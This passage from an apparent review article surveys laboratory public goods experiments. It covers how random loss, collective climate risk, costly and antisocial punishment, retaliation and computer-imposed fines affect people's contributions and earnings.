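| Experiment | Bad outcome | Probability | Contributions compared with no risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dickinson | Pool pays nothing | 30% | Lower |
| Gangadharan and Nemes | Pool pays nothing | 50% | Lower |
| Levati, Morone and Fiore | MPCR drops to 0.4 in a pair | 50% | Lower |
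| Levati and Morone | MPCR drops to 0.6 in a pair | 50% | Similar |
| Théroude and Zylbersztejn | MPCR drops to 0.3 | 50% | Similar |
| Vesely and Wengström | Both accounts pay nothing | 75% | Higher |
| Bilancini and colleagues | Player loses 40 points | 2.5% | Similar |

Among these seven, contributions fell only in the three games where chance could leave a fully cooperative group poorer than a group that gave nothing. This could happen because the private account was safe and the pool could return less than the members put in. In Vesely and Wengström's game, a bad draw wipes out kept tokens too, so cooperating never makes the group as a whole poorer. In Bilancini and colleagues' game, an unlucky player loses the same 40 points either way.

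Levati and Morone's idea about the worst outcome therefore also fits other researchers' experiments. But the games with the worst outcomes also had the most variable returns, and both loss aversion and ordinary caution predict lower contributions in them. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to change the worst outcome without changing the variability. Zhang and colleagues' card draw belongs with the games in which contributions fell, since a bad draw leaves full contributors with 10 tokens instead of 20.

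The length of the game also matters, because risk affected contributions in Vesely and Wengström's experiment almost entirely by keeping them from declining over the rounds. In Levati and Morone's pairs, contributions held roughly steady until the last round even without risk, so there was no decline to prevent.

### Losses that contributions can prevent

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) introduced the collective-risk social dilemma as a model of dangerous climate change. Six students each received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account in each of ten rounds. If the account held at least €120 at the end, an average of €20 per person, they kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they lost it all with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the treatment. Five of ten groups met the target at 90%, one of ten at 50% and none at 10%.

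The low success rates at 50% and 10% are not surprising. If every member gives €20, the group meets the target and each member keeps €20 for certain. If nobody gives anything, each member keeps an average of €20 when the probability of loss is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. Missing the target is clearly a failure of cooperation only at 90%, where giving nothing leaves an average of €4, and half of the groups still missed it.

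Luo, de Boer and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative climate action under background risk*, added a risk that contributions could not remove. Their 312 participants also played in groups of six, with 40 tokens each and a target of 120. A group that missed the target lost 90% of its remaining tokens for certain. In one treatment, every group also had a 20% chance of losing all its remaining tokens even if it met the target. Another treatment added the same risk but multiplied the remaining tokens by 1.25 to offset the expected loss.

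Fifteen of 17 groups met the target without the extra risk, 15 of 17 with it, and 17 of 18 with both the risk and the compensation. Groups facing the extra risk gave more in the first round, about 13 tokens versus 11. Luo and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because theory suggests that cautious people become more cautious about one risk when they face another. But the incentive to meet the target was very strong. A player who has given 20 tokens keeps 20 if the group succeeds and 2 if it fails. With the extra risk, those amounts average 16 and 1.6. Luo and colleagues caution that the result may not hold when groups lose less by failing. The experimenters also used the contributions to buy real carbon emission certificates, which gave participants another reason to contribute.

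Disasters may change behaviour only briefly. According to the Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026), simulated extreme events in one experiment raised contributions for a time but did not help groups succeed. Cooperative players made up for what others held back, which let those others profit.

Groups also struggle when they do not know exactly how much they need to contribute. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), a warning accurate to within 10% of the true target increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, but not reliably. A warning accurate only to within 30% did not have this effect.

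In all these games the threat of loss gives players a selfish reason to contribute, so the effect of risk is hard to separate from that of the incentive. Berlemann, Roggenkamp and Traub (2025) registered a trial designed to separate the two, *Climate-induced economic risks and cooperative behavior*. Groups of four play ten rounds, and each player's earnings from one round become the endowment for the next. In the risky treatment, every round carries a 20% chance of an extreme event that destroys up to half of a player's money, with less damage the more the group has contributed.

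A contributed token therefore brings an extra return by reducing the expected damage. Berlemann and co-workers cancel this by lowering the direct return on the pool. When all four players have the same endowment, the MPCR is 0.35 instead of 0.375, and the difference of 0.025 is the average damage that one token prevents for each member. Any difference in contributions would then not be due to a change in the players' average earnings.

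The researchers planned to recruit 400 participants between August and October 2025. In March 2026 the trial's registry entry still listed it as in development, with no data or papers, and no results seem to have been published.

### What players expected of one another

If risk reduces cooperation by damaging trust, players facing risk should expect others to contribute less. Vesely and Wengström asked participants to guess other people's contributions after the first decision, before they had seen any results, and paid them for accuracy. The average guess was 8.6 tokens with separate draws, 8.8 with a single draw and 8.7 without risk. Bilancini and colleagues also paid for accurate guesses and found that people expected others to give about half of the 20 points in every treatment. These guesses were about two points too low, but risk did not significantly lower them. Théroude and Zylbersztejn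 also found no effect of risk on expectations in their one-off game.

The exception is Levati, Morone and Fiore's experiment, in which players' initial expectations differed between the certain and the random return. This is also the experiment in which contributions nearly halved. If players expected less of their partners, they may simply have realised that partners had good reason to be cautious about contributing to a pool that could lose money.

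People who expect more from others do tend to contribute more. In Vesely and Wengström's experiment, players who expected one more token from others at the start gave about 0.6 more tokens per round. In *The role of beliefs, trust, and risk*, Kocher, Martinsson and colleagues (2011) studied the game without random loss and found that people who trusted others more, or expected more of them, also contributed more. Attitudes to risk were not associated with contributions. It is uncertain whether expectations cause contributions, because, as Bilancini and colleagues note, people who intend to give may assume that others are like them.

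Most of these questions came before anyone had seen a draw, so the answers show how people react to the prospect of a loss but not to the loss itself. The closest evidence on how people react after a loss comes from Vesely and Wengström. When each member had a separate draw, players who had just had a bad one gave 0.9 tokens less in the next round. When a single draw had wiped out the whole group's earnings, contributions did not fall significantly. A shared loss does not seem to have damaged cooperation, but this finding was exploratory, and Corazzini and Sugden had found no such difference between shared and separate losses.

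Two experiments in Spain tracked players' expectations for much longer. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* describes how groups of six played one round a day for 28 days. Each player received 100 points a day, and a group that contributed fewer than 300 in total risked losing that day's earnings. In every round the experimenters asked players what they expected others to do and what they thought others considered right. In the 2018 experiment, Szekely and co-workers found that a higher risk of loss led to stronger norms of contributing. However, contributions could prevent the loss in that game, so a higher risk also gave players a good reason to expect more of one another.

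## Experiments on costly punishment when the resource is safe

In early 1996, Fehr and Gächter tested in Zurich whether people would refuse to pay to punish others, as theory predicts for selfish players. Their 112 students played the four-player game described earlier, with a pool that could not be lost by chance. So many researchers have copied or adapted their design that it is the usual baseline for judging punishment under other conditions.

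### The two-stage game

In the rounds with punishment, players could assign points to one another at the prices described earlier. They then learned how much punishment they had received in total, but not from whom.

Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in an order that varied between sessions. In the Partner treatment, the same four people stayed together for all ten rounds. In the Stranger treatment, the computer reshuffled the 24 people in the session into new groups every round, so if punishment made a free rider contribute more, the benefit would almost always go to other players.

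| Average contribution out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round of the Partner treatment, 82.5% of players gave everything when punishment was possible, while 53% of the same players gave nothing when it was not. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became available and dropped as soon as it ended, so the threat alone accounted for part of the effect.

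Players mostly punished those who gave little. A Partner player who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, enough to lose about two thirds of that round's earnings. Players who gave more than the average received few points. When a Partner player gave less than 20 tokens and was punished, that player gave more in the next round in 89% of cases, by 4.6 tokens on average. Some might have given more anyway after an unusually low contribution, but contributions generally fell without punishment.

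The two conditions also differed in that players saw each person's contribution when punishment was possible but only the total when it was not. In the 1999 version of the paper, Fehr and Gächter mention two extra sessions without punishment in which players did see individual contributions. Those players gave the same amounts as players who saw only the total, so the difference in information does not explain the gap.

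Net earnings took longer to improve than contributions. Groups had to punish heavily in the early rounds to make the threat believable, and at first they earned less than without punishment. Partners earned more with punishment from the fourth round on, and strangers only in the last two rounds. By the final round the gain was about 20% for partners and 10% for strangers.

It is harder to explain why strangers punish at all. Fehr and Gächter found that free riding made cooperators angry, and angrier the further the free rider fell below the rest of the group. In 2002 they ran a further experiment with six rounds and new groups every round. They called the punishment altruistic, because the punishers paid for it and neither they nor their current group gained from it. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011), a meta-analysis of many such experiments, lists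 the 2002 result among the larger effects from groups that kept changing.

### Punishing people who contribute

Fehr and Gächter found that a few players also punished people who had given more than the average. They used a questionnaire to identify possible reasons, including mistakes, a wish to earn more than others, and revenge against people the players thought had probably punished them before. Such punishment was a minor problem in Zurich but a larger one elsewhere.

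In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 participant pools, from Boston to Muscat. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the target.

| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
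|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 pools and made no significant difference in the other five. Free riders received similar punishment almost everywhere, but antisocial punishment varied. In some cities, players punished generous members as harshly as free riders. Pools with more antisocial punishment contributed less, with a rank correlation of −0.90 across the 16 pools.

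Punishment can raise contributions without raising net earnings. In this game, each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total earnings, while each punishment point removes 4, counting the losses of both the punisher and the punished player. Boston's players gave 8.7 tokens more with punishment, which added about 5.2 tokens per player per round before subtracting punishment losses. An average of 1.3 punishment points per player per round would cancel that gain. Samara's players gave only 2 tokens more, so 0.3 points per player would cancel theirs.

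The correlation does not prove that antisocial punishment caused the low contributions. Pools that later punished antisocially already gave less in the first round, before anyone had been punished, so something about the players may explain both. The definition of antisocial punishment also includes cases that look like ordinary enforcement, such as when two players both give nothing and one punishes the other. Such pairs are more common where contributions are low.

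Herrmann and colleagues found that antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. Trust between strangers may matter too. But these measures have only one value per country, and there were only 15 countries. The statistical tests treated every group of four as separate evidence, which probably makes the links look stronger than they are.

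### Retaliation

Players in these experiments did not know who had punished them, but many seem to have guessed whom to blame. Across the 16 pools, the more punishment players received in one round, the more antisocial punishment they handed out in the next.

In 2008 Nikos Nikiforakis added a third stage to the public goods game, in which players could punish those who had just punished them. Contributors became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish.

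Balliet and colleagues list four effects on cooperation from this experiment, measured in standard deviations. The two largest are 1.03, for groups that changed every round, and 1.63, for groups that stayed together. The other two are 0.21 and 0.51. Balliet and colleagues do not label the treatments, but the two smaller effects presumably come from those with the third stage.

Outside the laboratory, people usually know who shouted at them or reported them. The ordinary two-stage game protects punishers in a way that a village or a workplace does not, so its results probably overstate how well punishment works.

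### Who pays for punishment

The worked round from the start also shows when second-order free riding pays. Three contributors each spent 2 tokens on punishment, leaving the free rider with 17.6. If one had declined to punish, that contributor would have kept 24 tokens and the two punishers 22 each. The free rider would have ended with 26.4, less than the 32 available under full cooperation, so the threat would still have worked. If two had declined, the free rider would have kept 35.2 tokens, and free riding would have paid.

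Second-order free riding is therefore tempting as long as enough others keep punishing. The strangers in Zurich show that many people resist this temptation, at least for ten rounds, but this does not mean that they benefit from doing so.

In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand, Fudenberg and Nowak let pairs of players punish each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is in effect a public goods game for two. The option to punish increased cooperation but not average earnings, because the costs of punishment cancelled the gains from cooperation. The players who earned the most tended to punish the least.

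In a pair, a player can respond to free riding by ceasing to cooperate, which hurts only the free rider and costs nothing extra. In a group of four, withholding a contribution hurts the two members who still contribute as much as the free rider, so a targeted fine is more useful. The result of Dreber and co-workers is therefore good evidence that punishment can be a poor investment for the punisher, but weaker evidence that larger groups would do better without it.

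The effect of punishment also depends on how long the game lasts. Fehr and Gächter's partners went from a loss to a gain within four rounds, which suggests that short games include the cost of establishing the threat of punishment but end before most of the benefit arrives. Gächter, Renner and Sefton tested this in 2008 with groups of three that played either 10 or 50 rounds. In the long game, punishment clearly raised net earnings as well as contributions. Once nearly everyone contributes, there is hardly anyone to punish, so the threat costs almost nothing to maintain. Balliet and colleagues put the effect on cooperation at 0.71 standard deviations for 10 rounds and 1.95 for 50.

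This is a strong reply for groups that expect to stay together in stable conditions, but it depends on punishment becoming rare after the early fines. Anything that keeps provoking punishment, such as revenge or a steady arrival of new members, would keep the costs high.

### When punishment uses up what people could contribute

Fehr and Gächter, like Herrmann and colleagues, gave every player 20 new tokens each round, so a player who had just lost everything to fines could still contribute as much as anyone else in the next round. Real groups often lack this protection, because money and labour they spend on a quarrel can't be used to repair a shared dam.

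Suppose that each player's earnings in one round became the endowment for the next, as in the game that Berlemann and co-workers registered. Suppose also that the worked example is the first round, and that the free rider gives everything in every later round if punished and nothing if not, while the other three keep contributing either way.

| Tokens held by the whole group | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
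|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody punishes | 116.0 | 159.2 | 211.0 |
| Contributors punish in round 1 | 83.6 | 133.8 | 214.0 |

The group that punished catches up in the third round, but only because a single punishment worked completely. If the free rider had to be punished again, or took revenge, the group would fall further behind, with less left to contribute each time. But contributors who see a free rider go unpunished usually give less over time, which would favour punishing.

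Under Fehr and Gächter's rules, punishment becomes less effective per token after a group has lost part of its wealth, because the price of a point is fixed in tokens while the damage is a percentage of the target's earnings. If all four players had started the worked round with 10 tokens instead of 20, the same 6 tokens spent on punishment would have taken 13.2 tokens from the free rider instead of 26.4. This does not happen under Herrmann and colleagues' rule, where each token spent takes away three. An experimenter who studies punishment after a loss therefore has to choose the price with care, or the rules alone could make punishment look weaker.

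### Fourteen conditions at once

Each of these experiments changed one or two features of the game and held the rest fixed. Group size, game length and the price of a fine differ between laboratories, so the results are hard to combine into a rule about when punishment is worthwhile.

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, instead varied 14 features at the same time. The 7,100 people they recruited online made 147,618 decisions under 360 sets of conditions. An earlier version, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, describes the design in detail.

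| Part of the game | What varied |
|---|---|
| Structure | 2 to 20 players; 1 to 30 rounds; MPCR from 0.06 to 0.7; free choice of contribution or all-or-nothing; money starts in the private account (opt-in) or in the pool (opt-out) |
| Information | Chat or no chat; others' earnings visible or hidden; identity of punishers and rewarders revealed or hidden; number of rounds known or unknown |
| Punishment and reward | Punishment possible or not; 1 to 4 coins per unit of punishment or reward; 1 to 4 coins lost per coin spent on punishing; rewards possible or not; 0.5 to 1.5 coins gained per coin spent on rewarding |

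The conditions came in pairs that differed only in whether they allowed punishment. In the first wave, Alsobay and colleagues spread 320 conditions evenly over the possible combinations and ran most of them only once, to test as many combinations as they could. In the second wave, they drew 40 new conditions at random, registered them in advance and ran each one 8 to 12 times.

Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment in the first wave and from 74% to 82% in the second. To compare net earnings across such different games, Alsobay and colleagues used a measure they call normalized efficiency:

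(group's earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) / (earnings if everyone contributes everything − earnings if nobody contributes)

A group scores 0 if it earns no more than it would have without any contributions, and 1 if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes. In the worked round, the group with one free rider scores 0.75 if it leaves the free rider alone and 0.075 if it punishes, so a single round of punishment can remove most of the gain from contributing.

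On average, punishment lowered this score from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, where the drop was borderline statistically significant. The effect varied widely across conditions. In the most favourable cluster of similar conditions in the first wave, punishment raised the score from 0.56 to 0.80, a gain of 43%. In the least favourable cluster, it lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.44, a loss of 44%. In the more careful second wave, the largest loss was again 44%, but the largest gain was 29%.

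These extremes probably overstate the true range, because the highest and lowest of 20 noisy estimates will be far apart even if the real effects are similar. Alsobay and colleagues calculate that only about a third of the variation between their estimates reflects real differences between conditions. The estimates still vary more than chance would easily produce, so the conclusion that punishment can help or harm depending on the conditions is sound.

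### Which conditions mattered

To find out which features of the game mattered, Alsobay and colleagues trained statistical models on the first wave. Each model used those features and the earnings of the matching group without punishment to predict a group's earnings with punishment. The researchers then tested the models on the 20 pairs of conditions in the second wave.

The best model, a regression that allows any two features to interact, explained 53% of the variation in the new results. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics, including six who had published on public goods games, and 500 members of the public to make the same predictions. None of them predicted the results more accurately than the model. The average academic forecast explained 2% of the variation and the average public forecast 5%, hardly better than guessing the same number every time.

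The test had only 20 pairs of conditions, so the size of the model's lead over the academics' average is uncertain, and the 95% interval for that lead just includes zero. The test was still demanding, because the team fixed the conditions in advance and the model had to predict new games instead of fitting old ones.

Alsobay and colleagues ranked the features by shuffling the values of one at a time in the test data and measuring how much worse the predictions became. Shuffling whether players could chat raised the error by 60%, more than three times as much as any other feature. Contribution framing (opt-in or opt-out) came next, at 18%, followed by whether contributions were free or all-or-nothing and the length of the game, at 11.5%. The visibility of others' earnings and the option to reward also helped the predictions.

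Chat made punishment more effective in nearly every setting. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that talking lets a group agree on what each member should give and who deserves a fine, which would reduce revenge and fines that seem arbitrary. Their data cannot confirm this because they did not test what the conversations changed.

The effects of other features depended on the game. Starting the game with the money in the pool made punishment more effective when players could withdraw any amount, but less effective when they had to withdraw all or nothing. Longer games made punishment more effective only when players could chat.

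That last result seems to conflict with the 50-round experiment by Gächter, Renner and Sefton, in which players could not talk and punishment still raised earnings in the long run. The results may differ because Alsobay and colleagues' longest games lasted 30 rounds, and because their players gave 73% of their endowment even without punishment, compared with about 38% among Fehr and Gächter's partners. When contributions are already high, punishment can raise them only a little, so its costs matter more.

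The price of punishment mattered very little. The amount a fine took from its target per coin spent was the least useful of all the features for predicting earnings. Alsobay and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have missed a real effect, but the meta-analysis by Balliet and colleagues is consistent with their result. It found that punishment had nearly the same effect on cooperation whether spending one unit of money took one, two, three or four units from the target.

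Random loss was not among the 14 features. Every game had a fixed MPCR, and the pool always paid out. Punishment was slightly more effective when the MPCR was higher. Random loss lowers the average MPCR, so it might make punishment slightly less effective, but this is uncertain because a pool that pays 0.3 for certain differs from one that pays 0.4 three times in four and otherwise nothing. Alsobay and colleagues also gave players a new endowment of 20 coins every round, so no group had to decide about punishment after losing what it had.

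Abdullah Almaatouq, a colleague of the second author, is cautious about applying the findings to policy. In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), he notes that such games differ greatly from real settings like vaccination or recycling, and advises policymakers to run a similar experiment in their own setting.

### What the older studies show when pooled

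Balliet and colleagues combined 187 results from 76 papers on punishment and reward. They measured each effect as the difference in average cooperation between groups with and without the incentive, divided by the standard deviation. The average effect of punishment was 0.70, and they found no sign that missing null results had inflated it.

The effects varied widely around that average. The true effects had a standard deviation of 0.53, which implies that punishment would lower cooperation in roughly one setting in ten. Among experiments modelled on Fehr and Gächter's, the average effect was 1.02 when groups stayed together and 0.37 when their members kept changing. It was 1.27 in Australia and about zero in Russia. Alsobay and colleagues could not have found such differences between countries because they varied only the game, not the type of participant.

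Pooling the studies therefore gives good evidence that punishment usually raises contributions, across many laboratories and rules. It is much less useful for explaining why the effect varies, because the older studies differ in several ways at once. For example, punishment that cost the punisher money raised cooperation more than free punishment did (0.78 compared with 0.52). Balliet and colleagues think that paying for a fine shows concern for the group. But other players nearly always imposed the costly fines and the experimenter imposed the free ones, so the effect of cost is hard to separate from the effect of who punishes. When Balliet and colleagues included both in one analysis, only the cost still mattered.

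The pooled effects also measure cooperation but not net earnings. Balliet and colleagues warn that an incentive can raise cooperation and still be a very inefficient solution. Even with an average effect of 0.70 on cooperation, punishment could leave groups poorer, and Alsobay and colleagues found that it did so on average.

Balliet and colleagues also did not compare safe pools with risky ones. Their data include a two-person experiment by Xiao and Kunreuther in which chance affected the players' losses, but they did not code chance as a feature of the studies.

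## Experiments that combine punishment with random loss

In *Punishment and Cooperation in Stochastic Social Dilemmas*, Xiao and Kunreuther (2012) compared two versions of the same game, one with random loss and one without, and let players punish in both. When the loss depended on chance, players punished free riders less often and cooperated less. Other experiments have combined sanctions with a threatened loss in larger groups, but they had no version without chance for comparison, so they cannot show whether chance weakens punishment.

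### A risk that two people share

Xiao and Kunreuther had in mind risks such as dangerous luggage on aircraft. An airline that inspects its own passengers' bags can still suffer a disaster because of a bag transferred from an airline that does not.

In the experiment, 310 students at the University of Pennsylvania played in pairs, keeping the same anonymous partner for ten periods. In each period, a player received 48 talers of laboratory currency, worth 50 cents each, and decided whether to invest 12 of them in protection. A bad event cost each player 24 talers. It never happened if both had invested, but happened 40% of the time if only one had and 64% of the time if neither had. In the version without chance, players lost the average amount for their pair's choices with certainty, rounded to whole talers.

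| Choices | Cost to a player with chance | Average | Cost without chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both invest | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| One invests: cost to the investor | 12 or 36 | 21.6 | 22 |
| One invests: cost to the other | 0 or 24 | 9.6 | 10 |
| Neither invests | 0 or 24 | 15.4 | 15 |

Both versions are social dilemmas. A player saves 2.4 talers on average by not investing if the partner invests, and 6.2 if the partner does not. But each player is 3.4 talers worse off on average if neither invests than if both do. Contributions can prevent the loss, as in a collective-risk social dilemma, but that does not explain a difference between the versions because the average incentives are almost the same in both.

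Some pairs could not punish. Others played under an unrestricted rule, which let either player punish the other, or a restricted rule, which let players punish only if they had invested and their partner had not. Each taler spent on punishment took three from the target, up to a maximum of 24. Players decided whether to punish after learning whether their partner had invested and whether the bad event had happened.

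### What chance did to punishment

Between 22 and 32 pairs played each version. The table shows how often players invested and their average net earnings per period.

| Rule | Investment with chance | Investment without chance | Net earnings with chance | Net earnings without chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 37% | 34% | 33.3 | 33.5 |
| Either player may punish | 48% | 52% | 30.9 | 30.8 |
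| Only investors may punish | 65% | 85% | 33.1 | 33.6 |

Without punishment, chance made little difference to investment. The restricted rule raised investment by 51 percentage points in the version without chance and by 29 points in the version with it, a statistically significant difference. The unrestricted rule did not significantly raise investment in either version.

Under the restricted rule, investors punished a partner who had not invested in 86% of cases without chance (about 32 of 37), but in only 56% of cases with it (about 40 of 71). The numbers are small, and several cases often come from the same pair. When Xiao and Kunreuther allowed for these repeated cases, the difference remained significant, though only at the 3% level in a one-sided test.

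In the game with chance, players who had lost more to punishment under the restricted rule were still more likely to invest in the next period. Punishment therefore seems to have been weak because people seldom used it, rather than because their partners failed to respond.

Under the unrestricted rule, chance made punishment less selective. Without chance, players punished 31% of non-investors and 8% of investors. With chance, they punished 21% and 16%, so investing gave a player little protection. Much of this punishment was retaliation, which is easy in a pair because each player knows who imposed the fine.

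Punishment did not raise net earnings under any rule, partly because cooperation added little to earnings in this game. Each player in a pair earns 36 talers on average when both invest and about 32.6 when neither does. Under the restricted rule, players spent an average of 0.32 talers per period on punishment in the version with chance and 0.44 in the version without it. Each taler spent also took three from the target, so the total cost was about 1.3 and 1.8 talers per player, which used up most of what players gained from investing more.

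### Was the free rider to blame or only taking a risk?

Xiao and Kunreuther think chance makes it less clear what deserves punishment. Without chance, a player who does not invest plainly gains at the partner's expense, but with chance the same choice can look like an acceptable gamble. If neither player invests and the bad event does not happen, both keep all 48 talers, the best result they can jointly reach. Some people may therefore think a sensible player takes the risk, while others may think everyone should pay for protection. Even people who would prefer their partner to invest may attribute a partner's failure to do so to a taste for risk rather than selfishness.

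This account fits the evidence better than a simple dislike of inequality does. When only one player invests, the investor ends up 12 talers behind the other, whether the loss is random or certain and whether or not it happens. Players who cared only about that gap would punish equally in all these cases, but participants punished less when the loss was random.

If investors care about intentions, the bad event should also have little effect on how often they punish. In the game with chance, it made no significant difference. Under the restricted rule, investors punished 62% of the time when the bad event had happened and 53% when it had not. Under the unrestricted rule, the figures were 17% and 19%.

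The test is less informative about players who punish harm. If both players had invested, the loss could not have happened, so a partner who did not invest is partly responsible for it. People who punish harm should therefore punish more after a loss. The gap between 62% and 53% is in that direction, but with only about 70 cases in total, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

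Xiao and Kunreuther did not ask players what they considered right, how much risk they liked to take or why they thought their partners had not invested, so ambiguity about blame is inferred from how people punished. Slower learning might explain the lower investment under chance. Xiao and Kunreuther cite Bereby-Meyer and Roth, who found that people learn to cooperate more slowly in a repeated game when chance affects their earnings. But slower learning does not easily explain why investors let more non-investors go unpunished.

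The stakes were also low, because the experimenters paid everyone a fixed $10 and then paid one randomly chosen pair for a single period. The detailed results cover only the first ten periods, before players changed partners. The abstract of the 2016 journal version of *Punishment and Cooperation in Stochastic Social Dilemmas* has a narrower conclusion, that chance reduces the advantage of the restricted rule over the unrestricted one.

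### From pairs to groups

It is uncertain how much of this effect would carry over to a group. In a pair, only the investor can punish. If three contributors in a group of four each punished a free rider independently, at the rates Xiao and Kunreuther observed, at least one would do so 99.7% of the time without chance and 91% of the time with it. If one fine is enough to deter free riding, the effect of chance almost disappears. If deterrence depends on the total punishment, chance still matters, because the average number of punishers falls from 2.6 to 1.7.

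However, contributors in a group may not act independently. Each can leave the punishing to the others, and doubts about whether the free rider deserves a fine give each a respectable reason to do so. Members who disagree about what is fair may also punish one another. But a group in which most people punish the same behaviour may settle such disagreements faster than a pair can.

The excuse for not paying may also differ between games. In Xiao and Kunreuther's game, a player who does not pay takes a risk, but when chance can destroy the common pool and private money is safe, not paying avoids one. Either excuse can hide selfishness, but people may forgive one more readily than the other.

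Xiao and Kunreuther conclude that when outcomes are uncertain, a community needs to make clear which behaviour it disapproves of, as well as prevent the punishment of cooperators. Alsobay and co-workers found that chat makes punishment more effective, which fits this advice, but their games had no random loss.

### Sanctions in groups that can prevent the loss

Grimalda, Belianin and colleagues (2022), in *Sanctions and international interaction improve cooperation to avert climate change*, tested punishment in groups of six. The 768 participants, students in Bonn, Kiel, Moscow and Tomsk, played over the internet in 128 groups. Some groups were entirely German, some were entirely Russian, and some had three members from each country. Half of the mixed groups knew that their partners were abroad, and the other half knew only that their partners were in another city.

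Each player received 60 tokens in each of ten periods and could put up to 50 of them into a common fund. If the fund reached 2,100 tokens by the end, nobody lost anything. Otherwise, each player could lose 75% of the money left in their private account, with a probability that fell steadily as the fund grew. A fund of 1,050 tokens, for example, left a 50% chance of loss.

Players in half of the groups could use the remaining 10 tokens per period to punish others. Fines rose faster than spending. One token spent on a target took away 1 token, five took away 15, and ten took away 55. A lone punisher could therefore do little compared with several members acting together. Everyone could see who had punished whom.

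The table shows average contributions as a share of the 2,100 tokens needed for complete safety.

| Group | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| German | 65% | 86% |
| Russian | 51% | 64% |
| Mixed, countries known | 65% | 82% |
| Mixed, countries not known | 65% | 87% |

Punishment raised contributions significantly in every kind of group except the Russian ones, where the increase was smaller and uncertain. Herrmann and co-workers found a similarly small gain in Samara, Russia, with a pool that could not be lost by chance. Russian players gave much more when they could punish and had German partners. They did so even without knowing where those partners lived, so their partners' behaviour seems to have mattered more than ideas about nationality.

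### Why a few fines were enough

Players spent 7% of the tokens they could have used for punishment, and in 70% of cases they spent nothing. Small fines often raised contributions. Players who were punished raised their contributions in the next period by about 4.3 tokens more than players who were not. Even a fine of one token, which was little more than a sign of disapproval, was associated with an increase of 1.8 tokens.

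Controlling for the target's contribution, Grimalda and colleagues found that German players in the national groups spent more than Russian players on punishing low contributors and less on punishing people who had given at least as much as the group's median member. In the mixed groups whose members knew their partners were abroad, the two nationalities punished in much the same way.

Contributors also had a simpler argument against free riders than in Xiao and Kunreuther's game, because each token in the fund made everyone safer by the same visible amount and the group had a common target. This may have made the expected behaviour clearer, but Grimalda and colleagues did not test this.

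The threat of loss did not make contributing profitable for a selfish player. In a group that has collected 61% of the target, the average without punishment, a token that a member keeps has an expected value of 0.71 tokens, because the member may later lose three quarters of it by chance. Putting the token in the fund makes the member's other savings safer, but this is worth only about 0.14 tokens to that member. The net loss of 0.57 is close to the 0.6 that a contributor loses on each token in the standard game. Players therefore needed another reason to contribute, and fear of fines could provide one.

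Groups with punishment contributed more but earned less, with average expected earnings of 247 tokens per player compared with 264 in groups without it. A group maximises its average earnings by collecting about 1,450 tokens, or 69% of the target. Groups without punishment collected about 1,290 tokens, and groups with punishment about 1,680. Before the cost of punishment, either total gives an average of a little over 270 tokens per member. The extra contributions therefore had almost no effect on earnings, and the fines reduced them.

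Grimalda and colleagues suggest that players were willing to pay for more safety than would maximise their earnings. To a cautious player who values earnings at their square root, the larger fund is worth about 8 tokens more than the smaller one. But average earnings fell by 17 tokens, so only a more cautious player would have benefited from punishment over ten periods. A longer game might have reduced the cost of punishment, as it did for Gächter, Renner and Sefton's groups.

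Every group in this experiment faced a possible loss, so the results cannot show whether the risk of loss made punishment more or less effective. The computer also drew the loss only after the last period, so nobody had to decide whether to punish after a loss.

### Fines that nobody had to choose

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Deterrence through punishment can resolve collective risk dilemmas in carbon emission games*, had a computer impose fines so that players did not have to decide who deserved punishment. Students at Wenzhou University in China played in groups of two, five or ten. Each started with 20 units of money and could give 0, 1 or 2 units in each of ten rounds. A group that collected an average of 10 units per member kept the rest of its money. A group that fell short had a 50% chance of losing everything in most sessions, and a 20% or 80% chance in others.

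Whenever a player gave nothing in a round, the computer fined that player 3 units with a fixed probability. Each fine cost 1 unit to impose, which the whole group paid in equal shares. Since nobody could refuse to pay for punishment, there was no second-order free riding.

A selfish player should contribute even when the probability of a fine is fairly low. In a group of five, giving nothing saves a player 1 unit, but if the player is fined it costs 3 units plus a 0.2-unit share of the cost of imposing the fine. Giving nothing is therefore worse on average once the probability of a fine exceeds about 31%, whatever the others do and however likely the final loss is.

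Players in groups of five responded only at much higher probabilities of a fine. They still gave nothing in roughly 30% of decisions at every probability up to 60%, where avoiding a payment of 1 unit cost them 1.92 units on average. Giving nothing became rare only at probabilities of 80% or more. The rules were the same for everyone and contributors could never be fined by mistake, so a rare penalty can fail even when its purpose is clear.

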